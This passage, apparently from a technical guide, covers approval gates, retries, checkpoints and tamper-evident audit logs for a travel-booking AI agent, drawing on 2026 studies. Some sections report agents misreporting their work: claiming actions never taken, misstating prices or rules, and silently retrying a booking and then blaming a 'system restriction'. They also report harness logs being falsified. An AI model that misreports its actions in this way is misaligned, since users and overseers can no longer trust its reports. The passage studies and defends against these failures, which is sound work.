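The agent could not see some of the changes without a signal, so the first column is partly a result of the design. But even when the agent's ordinary read tools would have revealed the change, most runs ended badly. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it, but helped the other models much less. Notices worked far better, so the harness should tell the agent when an approval lapses. The harness still needs its own check at the moment of the write, because a notice can arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice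 happened because Qwen had requested the write before the notice could reach it.

Checking approval at the moment of the write is difficult when the approval and the booking are in different systems, because the airline can't look up whether the user has changed their mind. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a grant, a verifiable permission for one action, issued by a system the agent doesn't control. It names the exact action, the version of the record and the policy version. It expires soon and works once, and the service uses it up in the same operation as the write. An issued grant stays valid until it expires even if the user withdraws the approval, so its life should be short.

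Few airlines are likely to accept such grants from a travel agent's software, but the harness can store them itself and check them just before it sends a booking. This leaves a small gap between the check and the sale. If the user approves the complete proposal after both searches, the harness can create separate single-use grants for the flight, the hotel and the invitation, so the user answers only one prompt.

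### Pausing and resuming a run

An approval can take minutes or days, so the harness has to save the run and free the computer for other work. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, the run records an interruption in place of the tool call and returns a state that the developer can store. Once the user decides, the developer's application marks the pending call as approved or rejected and continues the same run from the stored state. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait for months, with an optional time limit. For agents that act by writing code, Cloudflare reruns the code from the start after the approval. It replays completed calls from a durable log, carries out the approved call and continues.

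For the trip, the saved state would include the conversation, both search results and the pending flight booking. When the user says yes, the harness should do the following.

1. Look up the approval in a record that the agent can't edit, and confirm that it belongs to this run, hasn't expired and is unused.
2. Compare the saved booking call with the one the user approved.
3. Fetch the fare and the room's availability again and compare them with the approved terms.
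4. Run the gate again, because the policy or the amount spent may have changed.
5. Mark the grant for the flight as used, then send the booking.

The harness marks the grant as used before it sends the booking. If it sent the booking first and crashed before marking the grant, it could restart and buy a second ticket. If it crashes after marking the grant but before sending the booking, the user has no ticket and has to answer another prompt, which is a much smaller loss.

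Existing software often skips some of these checks. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten agent runtimes (ready-made harnesses and related software kits). For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether tools ran only with the approved arguments. Three always ran what the user had approved, and one did so unless someone could write to its stored sessions. The other four could run changed arguments. OpenAI's kit rejected a resumed run whose arguments differed from the approved ones, while LangGraph and Agno ran whatever arguments the saved state contained.

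Checking that a tool call's arguments match the approved ones won't catch a fare that has changed since approval. According to Santos-Grueiro, neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands kit rechecks the approval policy or any outside state when the tool runs. These findings apply to the default behavior, and developers can add the checks themselves.

Kodathala and colleagues also built a gateway that prevents changes to a call after approval. The gateway stores the proposed call and shows it to the user. Once the user approves, the agent sends only an identifier, and the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent also sends different arguments, the gateway refuses. In scripted tests, attempts to change a call after approval or reuse an old approval always succeeded when the approval named only the run or session, and none succeeded with the gateway.

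A resumed run must also handle a refusal correctly. If the user rejects the flight, the run must not go on to book the hotel. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) examines whether the software uses each answer only once and whether a different answer leads to a different branch, and it cites observed failures of this kind.

### When an approved booking fails

Single-use approval can block a retry of an action the customer has already approved. The NOMOS airline gate uses up the customer's explicit yes as soon as it allows a write, even if the write then fails. In one of Yu and colleagues' test runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because some data was in the wrong format. The agent retried the same booking without telling the customer, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologised for a "system restriction"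 and transferred the customer to a human, although it could have asked the customer to confirm again.

Yu and colleagues defend blocking an agent from retrying on its own, arguing that its calls could otherwise drift arbitrarily far from the one the user approved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has the same rule, so a permit for an exact call is used up even if the tool fails.

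Asking for approval again before every attempt leads to many more questions. When Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over successful runs of an agent without a gate, the rules would have refused 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second write after a single approval. A live agent can ask again after a refusal, so these figures are closer to a count of extra questions than of lost bookings. The retail results also depend on how many writes one approval may cover. If it covers only one, the gate raised the share of runs that succeeded without a violation from 41.0% to 47.8%. If it covers several, the share was already 47.1% without the gate.

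The alternative is to treat an unchanged retry as the same action if it carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out at most once. The user approved one ticket, and retrying the purchase won't buy a second as long as the airline honours the key.

Asking the user to approve a retry catches any differences from the original call, but it doesn't prevent a duplicate. After a timeout, neither the user nor the agent knows whether the ticket exists, so if the user says yes and the harness sends a new request, they may end up with two tickets. An idempotency key prevents the duplicate, but the harness still has to detect whether the retry differs from the original call.

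The failed booking in the NOMOS case also shows that "unchanged" needs a definition. A call that failed because of badly formatted data will usually fail again unless the format changes. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway puts arguments into a standard form before comparing them, for example by converting email addresses to lower case. A travel harness could do the same with dates, so that "9 March 2026" and "2026-03-09" count as the same. A different passenger name would still need a new approval.

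For the flight, the second rule seems better if the airline honours idempotency keys, the approval hasn't expired and the fare is still within the limit. The harness should create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. Without a reliable key, the harness should check whether a ticket exists before asking the user again.

### Comparing the result with the approval

An approved call can also have effects that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database rule then automatically adds a notification. The call succeeds with exactly the approved arguments, but the user approved only the change to the invoice.

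Their system, EffectMatch, published in September 2026, compares the approved changes with the actual ones. It works as follows.

1. The application lists the changes that the action may make, before the action runs.
2. EffectMatch ties this list to the current state of the task, the policy and an expiry time, and claims a one-use permission.
3. It runs the action in a database transaction that it can still cancel, and records every change.
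4. It compares the recorded changes with the list and saves the verdict.

If the records are complete, the verdict is "exact" when they match the list and "diverged" when they don't. If EffectMatch can't confirm that the records include every change, the verdict is "indeterminate". Later steps run only if the verdict is "exact". In the invoice example, the verdict is "diverged", so EffectMatch cancels both the payment status and the notification.

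For the flight, the list might contain one seat and one charge of €420. If the airline also sold the user insurance for €18, the result would count as diverged. If the airline never answered, the result would be indeterminate, and the harness would not go on to book the hotel.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They replayed each task three times without a fault, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. They compared EffectMatch with saving every result and with discarding the result whenever a tool reported an error.

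| Outcome, out of 618 runs | Save everything | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct results saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Discarding results after an error lost 21 correct ones, because some agents had recovered. It also missed every harmful duplicate, because repeating the write caused no error. In a separate test with the single-use check turned off, all 20 replayed approvals produced a duplicate.

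The perfect scores depend on knowing the right result in advance. For the 206 tasks, the list of approved changes came from recorded runs without faults, so the test shows that the comparison works but not that a developer could write such lists for new tasks. On twelve other business tasks, the researchers wrote the lists from the request, the starting data and the business rules, and EffectMatch again saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. This evidence is more convincing but covers far fewer tasks.

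To reject a change before it becomes permanent, EffectMatch also needs the service it protects to let it hold the change, inspect all of its effects and then save or cancel it. A company can arrange this for its own database, but an outside airline may offer only a booking request and a confirmation. In that case, EffectMatch can restrict the request, read the booking afterwards and stop the steps that follow, but it can't undo the sale.

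In a test of this weaker form on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues changed an item's title without notifying the agent. EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 runs and blocked the next step, but the changed title stayed in place. In the trip example, reading the booking back could stop the agent from reserving a hotel for the wrong dates, but it wouldn't recover the €420.

### When a restored checkpoint revives an approval

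A harness can save a checkpoint, a copy of the run at one moment, and return to it after a crash or to try a different plan. Restoring the checkpoint resets the agent's files and conversation, but the airline keeps the booking. If the harness stores the "used" mark for an approval inside the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint also resets that mark.

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint just after the user approves the flight. It then books the flight, marks the approval as used and crashes. When it restores the checkpoint, the approval appears unused and the flight unbooked, so the agent buys another ticket. In *ACRFence* (2026), the agent repeated an irreversible action in all ten test runs that restored a checkpoint from before the action, and in none of ten runs without a restore. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the approval mechanisms they audited would run an approved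 call twice after such a rollback.

Restoring a checkpoint saved before an approval causes a different problem. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask the school to approve the same purchase again, or continue with the second supplier although it has already authorised payment to the first.

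The remedy in this August 2026 paper is to keep the record of approvals and authorised calls outside the agent, where restoring a checkpoint can't change it. If the restored agent repeats a call for the same action, the runtime reuses the earlier authorisation and returns the original confirmation without contacting the supplier again.

The text of a call isn't enough to tell whether it repeats an earlier action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may write a slightly different request after a restore, so the service treats it as new. Identical requests can also be separate actions, as when a user wants two seats on the same flight and the tool books one at a time. Zheng and colleagues prove that a runtime needs to record which action each call refers to, because two histories with the same calls and authorisations can require opposite decisions.

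The travel harness should therefore give each approved purchase its own identifier and store it outside the checkpoint. After a restore, the harness can look up the flight's identifier, find the airline's confirmation and pass it to the model, which can then continue with the hotel.

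## Recording each step in an audit log

Suppose the harness writes one log entry per call, after the service responds. It sends the booking for the €420 flight and the airline sells the ticket, but the harness crashes before it writes the entry. After the restart, the log contains two searches and no booking. The harness may then buy a second ticket without checking whether the airline already sold one, and anyone who later investigates the double charge will find only one purchase in the log.

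To prevent this, the harness can write one log entry before the call and another after it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that logs its decision about each call before the call can have any effect. An entry written before the call can also include what the harness needs to find the booking after a crash.

### Two entries for one flight

For the flight, the two entries might look like this.

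| Field | Intent, before the call | Result, after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:14 |
| Call | `book_flight` with flight, date, passenger, refund terms and price of €420 | The request exactly as the harness sent it |
| Facts the gate used | Airline's current fare €420; confirmed €0, pending €0 | |
| Rule applied | Budget rule, version 3: 0 + 420 is within 900, so allow | |
| Approval | The user's grant for this flight at €420, now used | |
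| Idempotency key | trip-51-flight | trip-51-flight |
| Outcome | None yet | Confirmed, with booking reference; €420 charged |

The harness has to wait until the intent entry is safely on disk before it sends the booking. If there is no intent entry after a crash, the harness never sent the booking. If both entries exist, the result entry records the outcome. If there is only an intent entry, the airline may or may not have sold the ticket, because the crash could have come just before or just after the request went out. The harness then has to check, using the key and exact arguments from the log.

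If the airline doesn't answer, the result entry should record that, for example "no answer after 30 seconds". If the ticket later turns out to exist, the harness adds a new entry and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each call that the gate rejects also needs an entry with the rule and the reason. Otherwise the log would look the same whether an agent tried to book the €490 hotel ten times or never tried.

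Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller list of fields, including the prompt the approver saw, the sources the agent had read and the agent's software version. They record the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, which would expose the approval mechanisms that run changed arguments. They leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Surapani and colleagues would also log the user's original task, so a reader can connect each call to its purpose.

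Separate fields make a log much easier to search than free text. In one incident simulated by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for a particular guardrail decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the questions themselves, so the example doesn't show how much time a real investigator would save. Logging also takes little time or storage. With all its protections switched on, their recorder used a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

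### One record for recovery and audit

The harness can use these entries to recover from a crash, and an auditor can use them to find out what happened, but these uses have different requirements.

| | Recovery | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The harness, seconds or minutes later | The user, an employer or an outside auditor, perhaps months later |
| Question | Does the ticket exist, and what comes next? | Did the rules allow the purchase, and who approved it? |
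| Most important fields | Exact arguments, idempotency key, latest status | Rule version, approval, rejected calls |
| Runs of interest | Unfinished ones | All of them |
| When the data can go | Once the trip is complete | At the end of the retention period |

Some logged details are useful only for crash recovery or only for auditing. To repeat a booking, the harness may need the passenger's passport number, which an auditor will rarely want to see. The harness can therefore encrypt such details and delete them after the trip. An auditor needs the rule version to judge an old purchase, but it matters little after a crash because the harness runs the gate again.

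The harness can rely on its own storage, but an auditor may be investigating the company that runs the harness, and that company could have changed the log.

### Violations in successful runs

An auditor has to read successful runs too, because an agent can break the rules and still reach the right result, as in a few of FORGE's retail tests.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success" and measured how common it is. In their study, published in March 2026, three models worked through the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then read the policy and the full transcript of each run and looked for six kinds of violation:

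- breaking a policy rule
- misstating a policy rule to the customer
- claiming an action that the agent didn't take
- misreporting data, such as a price
- ignoring what the customer asked for
- leaving a customer's question unanswered

A success with at least one of these violations counted as corrupt. The last column is calculated from the rounded success rates.

| Agent and domain | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
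|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but followed the rules in far fewer of them. An operator who compared only their success rates would therefore choose the model that breaks more rules.

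GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so the judging might have been biased in its favour. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt, and agreed with 94% to 95% of the judgments, depending on the agent. This check can't reveal violations that the judge missed. The measure also treats all violations alike, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden cancellation. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though violations were still common in Sadon and colleagues' more recent tests.

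Many of these violations were in what the agent told the customer. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly promised an action, got the customer's confirmation and then never made the tool call. A log of tool calls alone doesn't record such a promise, so the travel log should include the agent's messages to the user. If the agent describes the €390 room as refundable until the day of arrival, an auditor can compare that statement with the deadline in the hotel's search result.

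### A hash chain on three entries

To make later changes to the log detectable, the harness can link its entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some data. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. In aiAuthZ, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it and its own hash:

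own hash = SHA-256(previous hash, entry number, contents)

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash, 3 times the entry number, and the amount in euros. Suppose the user approved a flight at €420, but the airline charged €455.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
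|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intent: flight, €420 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 420 = 423 | 423 |
| 2 | Result: flight, €455 charged | 423 | 7 × 423 + 3 × 2 + 455 = 3,422 | 422 |
| 3 | Intent: hotel, €390 | 422 | 7 × 422 + 3 × 3 + 390 = 3,353 | 353 |

The operator now wants to hide the overcharge by changing €455 to €420 in entry 2.

1. If the operator changes only the amount, recalculating entry 2 gives 387, but the entry still contains 422. The check fails at entry 2.
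2. If the operator also replaces the stored hash with 387, entry 3 still gives 422 as the previous hash. The check fails at entry 3.
3. If the operator rewrites entry 3 as well, its hash becomes 7 × 387 + 3 × 3 + 390 = 3,108, so 108. Every check passes.

SHA-256 doesn't prevent the third step, because anyone can calculate a SHA-256 hash. The only remaining sign of the change is that the chain now ends in 108 instead of 353. Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold the latest hash. Kodathala suggests copying it to storage that nobody can overwrite or to a public log. The travel operator could also print the hash on the confirmation it sends the user.

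Checking the chain shows where the first break is and whether it is a missing entry number, a wrong previous hash or contents that don't match their hash. But the check can't detect the removal of the last entry, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a plain chain, they detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. They detected none of ten forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. The full system, which also publishes a combined hash for every 100 events, detected all the edits, deletions and forks.

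It publishes these hashes on a public blockchain, which costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. The researchers think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party beforehand. They consider a chain with write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits.

An outside copy of the latest hash protects only the entries already in the log at that point. A trip with five calls produces perhaps a dozen entries, so if the travel operator publishes a hash every 100 entries, the trip could be over long before the first one is out. The operator should instead publish the latest hash after each purchase.

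### Erasing personal data

The flight entry contains a passenger's name and perhaps a passport number, and the operator may later have to delete these details. Deleting the whole entry would break the chain. aiAuthZ therefore stores the sensitive contents in encrypted form next to the entry, and the chain covers only a hash of them. To erase the data, the gateway clears the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes the check because nothing it covers has changed. An auditor can see that the agent proposed a booking and that the gate allowed it, but can't see who the passenger was.

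A plain hash of a passport number is weak protection, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The harness should mix a random value into the hash and delete that value along with the contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder derives each event's encryption key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. The researchers don't claim that deleting keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They say this depends on the country, the retention policy and whether someone could still link the remaining data to a person.

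### Entries that the harness never wrote

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. The chain is still valid if the harness omits a booking or records a false confirmation, so it doesn't guarantee that the entries are accurate or that the log is complete, with an entry for every event.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider record the model's replies falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

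The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the two logs, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as fabrications. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

That was the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance what was false. They next applied the method to altered logs in five formats, checking one log at a time without the original. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when using only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Adding more exceptions reduced the false alarms to one. In a further test, they fixed all the rules before the runs, and the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered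 logs.

Logs can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. In 19 of 28 runs, unmodified SWE-agent produced logs that looked complete but omitted tool calls the model had requested. For example, when the model requested several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. One model flagged 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

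A second log can repeat the first log's errors if both get their information from the harness. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's own log. The record of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result as that log. Only the record of processes, which included the test's exit code, showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the travel harness reports a failed hotel booking to the model as successful, a record of their messages will contain the same error, and exposing it will require a record from the hotel or the bank.

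These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to bookings. For purchases, the operator can often check the log against a second record, the card statement. A charge with no log entry suggests that the purchase was made outside the logged path or that its entry is missing. A confirmed purchase with no charge suggests that the confirmation was invented or that the payment hasn't gone through yet.

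### Checking a claim about an agent

Operators often make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every purchase". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for judging the claim against those records.

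- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- Supported: the records cover every action in the period, and each one followed the policy.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao works through the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that a person approves every external email, but its actual policy covers only those with attachments. Each of these must have a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The agent writes its own log, a separate authorisation server records the grants, and a separate mail gateway records every delivery. Zhao constructed the records as a teaching case and did not run an agent.

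| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| Email 19: agent, server and gateway agree on recipient and attachment | This email followed the policy | The claim still depends on all the others |
| Email 23: the chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server has no grant | Claim contradicted | The server's log is complete, so no grant existed |
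| Email 31: the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | The grant may have been in the lost log |
| The agent's signed log has three emails, but the gateway has four | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have used the same account |

Email 23 shows the difference between a logged confirmation and a grant. The agent's interface wrote the confirmation, and that record shows only that someone or something confirmed under a user's account. The authorisation server issues a grant, so the agent can't write one. Neither record shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

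A single email sent without a valid grant disproves the claim that every email had one, but supporting the claim takes evidence about all the emails the agent sent. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, each with a valid grant. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out, so an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether this happened. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the log passes every check in both cases. Zhao proves this formally, assuming the independent records are accurate. The proof shows that an auditor needs evidence of every action from a source other than the agent's own log, but not that any particular gateway provides it. Zhao hasn't tested how well auditors would do with the method.

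For the conference trip, the operator's claim could become "The user approved a grant for every purchase that the agent made in March, naming the item and the highest price." The harness writes the log, a separate approval service records the grants, and the bank supplies the card statement. If the statement shows an €18 insurance charge and the approval service has no grant for it, it may still be impossible to tell whether the claim is true, because the user could have bought the insurance with the same card. Giving the agent its own card number and requiring it to use that number for every purchase would show who made the charge.

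### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The full text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it after release. It lists fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems. The article doesn't mention hash chains, outside copies or entries before and after a call.

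The duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this postponed the rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement
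- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

An agent that books conference trips for its user would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Travel booking isn't one of the areas that Lewis Silkin or Surapani and colleagues name, and even within those areas the Act exempts some systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The other route to high-risk status concerns products and their safety components. Under the amending regulation, a system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function.

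The classification depends on the intended purpose, so it could change if the operator sold the same software for something else. For example, using the agent's records to judge an employer's staff could fall under the employment category. Other laws apply whatever the classification, including the GDPR, which covers the personal data in the log and a user's right to see it.

### Draft standards

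Several standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance, but none of the following drafts was final in September 2026, and none creates a legal duty. Two come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zhao reports that NIST AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore has no defined place for an approval gate. NIST AI 200-2, from August, covers evaluating AI systems. Neither draft specifies which calls the travel operator should log.

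Two draft standards deal with logging itself. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao could not obtain the text of either.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has more specific proposals. One draft, which Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, defines a log format for agents with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures. Another, the *AI Identity Management System* from September 2026, requires compliant software to keep tamper-evident audit records. It also states that a confirmation in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorisation by itself.

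The same draft sets out seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action the agent requested, but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A travel log with only these fields could show that the agent had permission to book a flight, but not which flight it booked or whether the price was €420 or €455.

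## Retrying a call that failed or timed out

If the booking for the €420 flight times out, a retry may buy a second ticket, but giving up may leave the user with none. Most other failures are easier to handle because the harness can detect that the call has had no effect.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Did the call take effect? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary refusal | The airline is receiving too many requests | No | Wait, then send the same call |
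| Invalid request | The passenger's date of birth is missing | No | Correct the call |
| Policy rejection | The hotel would take the trip over €900 | No | Don't repeat it; propose something else or ask the user |
| Ambiguous outcome | No reply, or a general server error | Unknown | Look for the booking, or retry with an idempotency key |

Web services report failures with status codes. Codes in the 400s generally mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. But the same code can mean different things at different companies. At Duffel, which sells flights and hotel rooms from many suppliers, code 503 means that no booking exists and the client can try again later. Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests* warns that a booking may have gone through despite a 503.

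Advice on retries can differ even within one company. Booking.com's general guide, *Understanding and handling API errors*, recommends retrying after server errors. Its bookings guide, *Create orders*, adds that the client must retry in a way that can't create a duplicate. The harness therefore needs a list of what each tool's errors mean, and it should treat any unlisted error from a write call as ambiguous.

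Server errors are common enough to plan for. Expedia Group's *Common error responses* tells developers to expect up to 5–6% of booking calls to fail with a server error. If 5% of calls fail, about one in ten trips that need both a flight and a hotel booking would have at least one failure.

### Growing waits and a limit on attempts

If the airline's server is overloaded, retrying immediately adds to the overload. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends exponential backoff, in which the client multiplies the wait after each failure, up to a maximum. For example, the client might wait 1, 2 and then 4 seconds. The client should also vary each wait by a random amount, so that thousands of clients whose calls failed at the same moment don't all retry at the same moment.

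How long to wait before the first retry depends on the error. Under defaults that AWS scheduled for November 2026, its client software starts from 50 milliseconds after a brief fault, but from one second if the service is limiting its requests. Each client also has 500 retry tokens. A retry after a brief fault uses 14, so a full allowance permits 35 such retries. Travel services can require much longer waits. Expedia Group asks clients that have sent too many requests to wait at least five minutes.

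The client also needs a limit on attempts, and only one layer of software should retry. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, a request passes through five layers, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts failing, it receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 requests instead of one. Similarly, if a travel agent's model, its harness and the airline's client software each try three times, the airline may receive 27 requests for one ticket.

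The harness is the best layer for retrying write calls because it holds the approval, the log and the idempotency key. The developer should switch off retries in the client software below it and give the model only the final result.

### Three worlds behind one timeout

After the timeout, the flight booking could be in any of three situations. The table shows what happens in each if the harness waits one minute, looks up the user's bookings, and books again only if the flight isn't there. The harness doesn't use an idempotency key.

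| What happened to the request | What the lookup shows | What the harness does | Tickets in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No booking | Books again | 1 |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | A booking | Continues with the hotel | 1 |
| It is still in flight and will run later | No booking | Books again | 2 |

The lookup finds the ticket if the booking went through and only the confirmation was lost. If there is no booking, the lookup can't show whether the request never ran or just hasn't run yet. If the agent retries and the original request then runs too, the user pays €840.

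Some services take minutes to show a new record, which causes a similar mistake. The harness may look up the ticket and find nothing even though the airline has already sold it.

### LIMBO: duplicates in nine models

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents handle these situations. LIMBO, the test environment that Li built at Microsoft, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its tasks include charging several customers for an invoice and announcing a release on two platforms. LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault, such as a timeout after the write has run, a misleading server error or a batch that stops halfway. In September 2026, Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models.

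LIMBO keeps its own list of every effect, so scoring doesn't depend on the agent's report. An episode counts as an exactly-once success if the agent completes the task and no action happens more often than it should. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The table shows how often agents caused duplicates in the basic test. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

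| What happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The write ran, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The write ran, but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled a lost reply almost perfectly because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. When the request was still in flight, that check found nothing, and the models sent a second request at rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

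All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using a lookup that showed new records after a known delay, such as two minutes, and they waited that long after the error before checking. But the original request didn't run until 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the delay started only then, so the record existed but wasn't visible yet when the agents looked.

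Agents made fewer duplicate writes when they had no lookup. Among frontier models, 13% of writes without a lookup ended in duplicates, compared with 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with one that lagged. Without a lookup, the agents usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the true outcome and normally answered within 15 simulated minutes. An airline's support desk may be slower and less certain. Still, the result shows that a lookup can do harm if the agent treats "not found" as proof that the original write will never go through.

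These rates may understate duplicates in ordinary use, because every task ended with a reminder to do each action exactly once. When Li removed the reminder for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in flight.

### Why no lookup is enough

Li proves that better checking can't solve the problem of requests in flight. The proof compares two cases in which a booking without an idempotency key times out. In the first, the original request never runs, and the agent follows a recovery policy that always gets the ticket within a time T. In the second, the original request runs after a delay longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a new booking takes to appear in the lookup. The same policy then always buys two tickets.

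1. In the first world, the original request never runs. The agent can get a ticket only by sending the booking again, so the policy does this at some point within T.
2. In the second world, the original request runs after a delay longer than T + λ. Until then, every lookup returns "no booking", exactly as in the first world.
3. The policy can act only on what the agent observes. The observations are the same in both worlds, so the agent sends the booking again in the second world too.
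4. The airline sells a ticket for the second request and later carries out the first one as well.

If the policy always finishes within 10 minutes and new bookings take 2 minutes to appear, any delay over 12 minutes produces a second ticket. The agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee that it will finish, for example by reporting that it doesn't know whether the ticket exists.

The agent can also avoid it if the airline guarantees a maximum delay. The agent then waits for that time plus λ, checks once for a ticket and books again only if there is none. Li tested this approach first with requests in flight always running after 90 seconds, and then with the delay varying from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows exactly-once success for four models, three of them frontier models.

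| Approach | Delay always 90 s | Delay 40 s to 2 h | Average time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up at once | 38% | 36% | 2.8 min |
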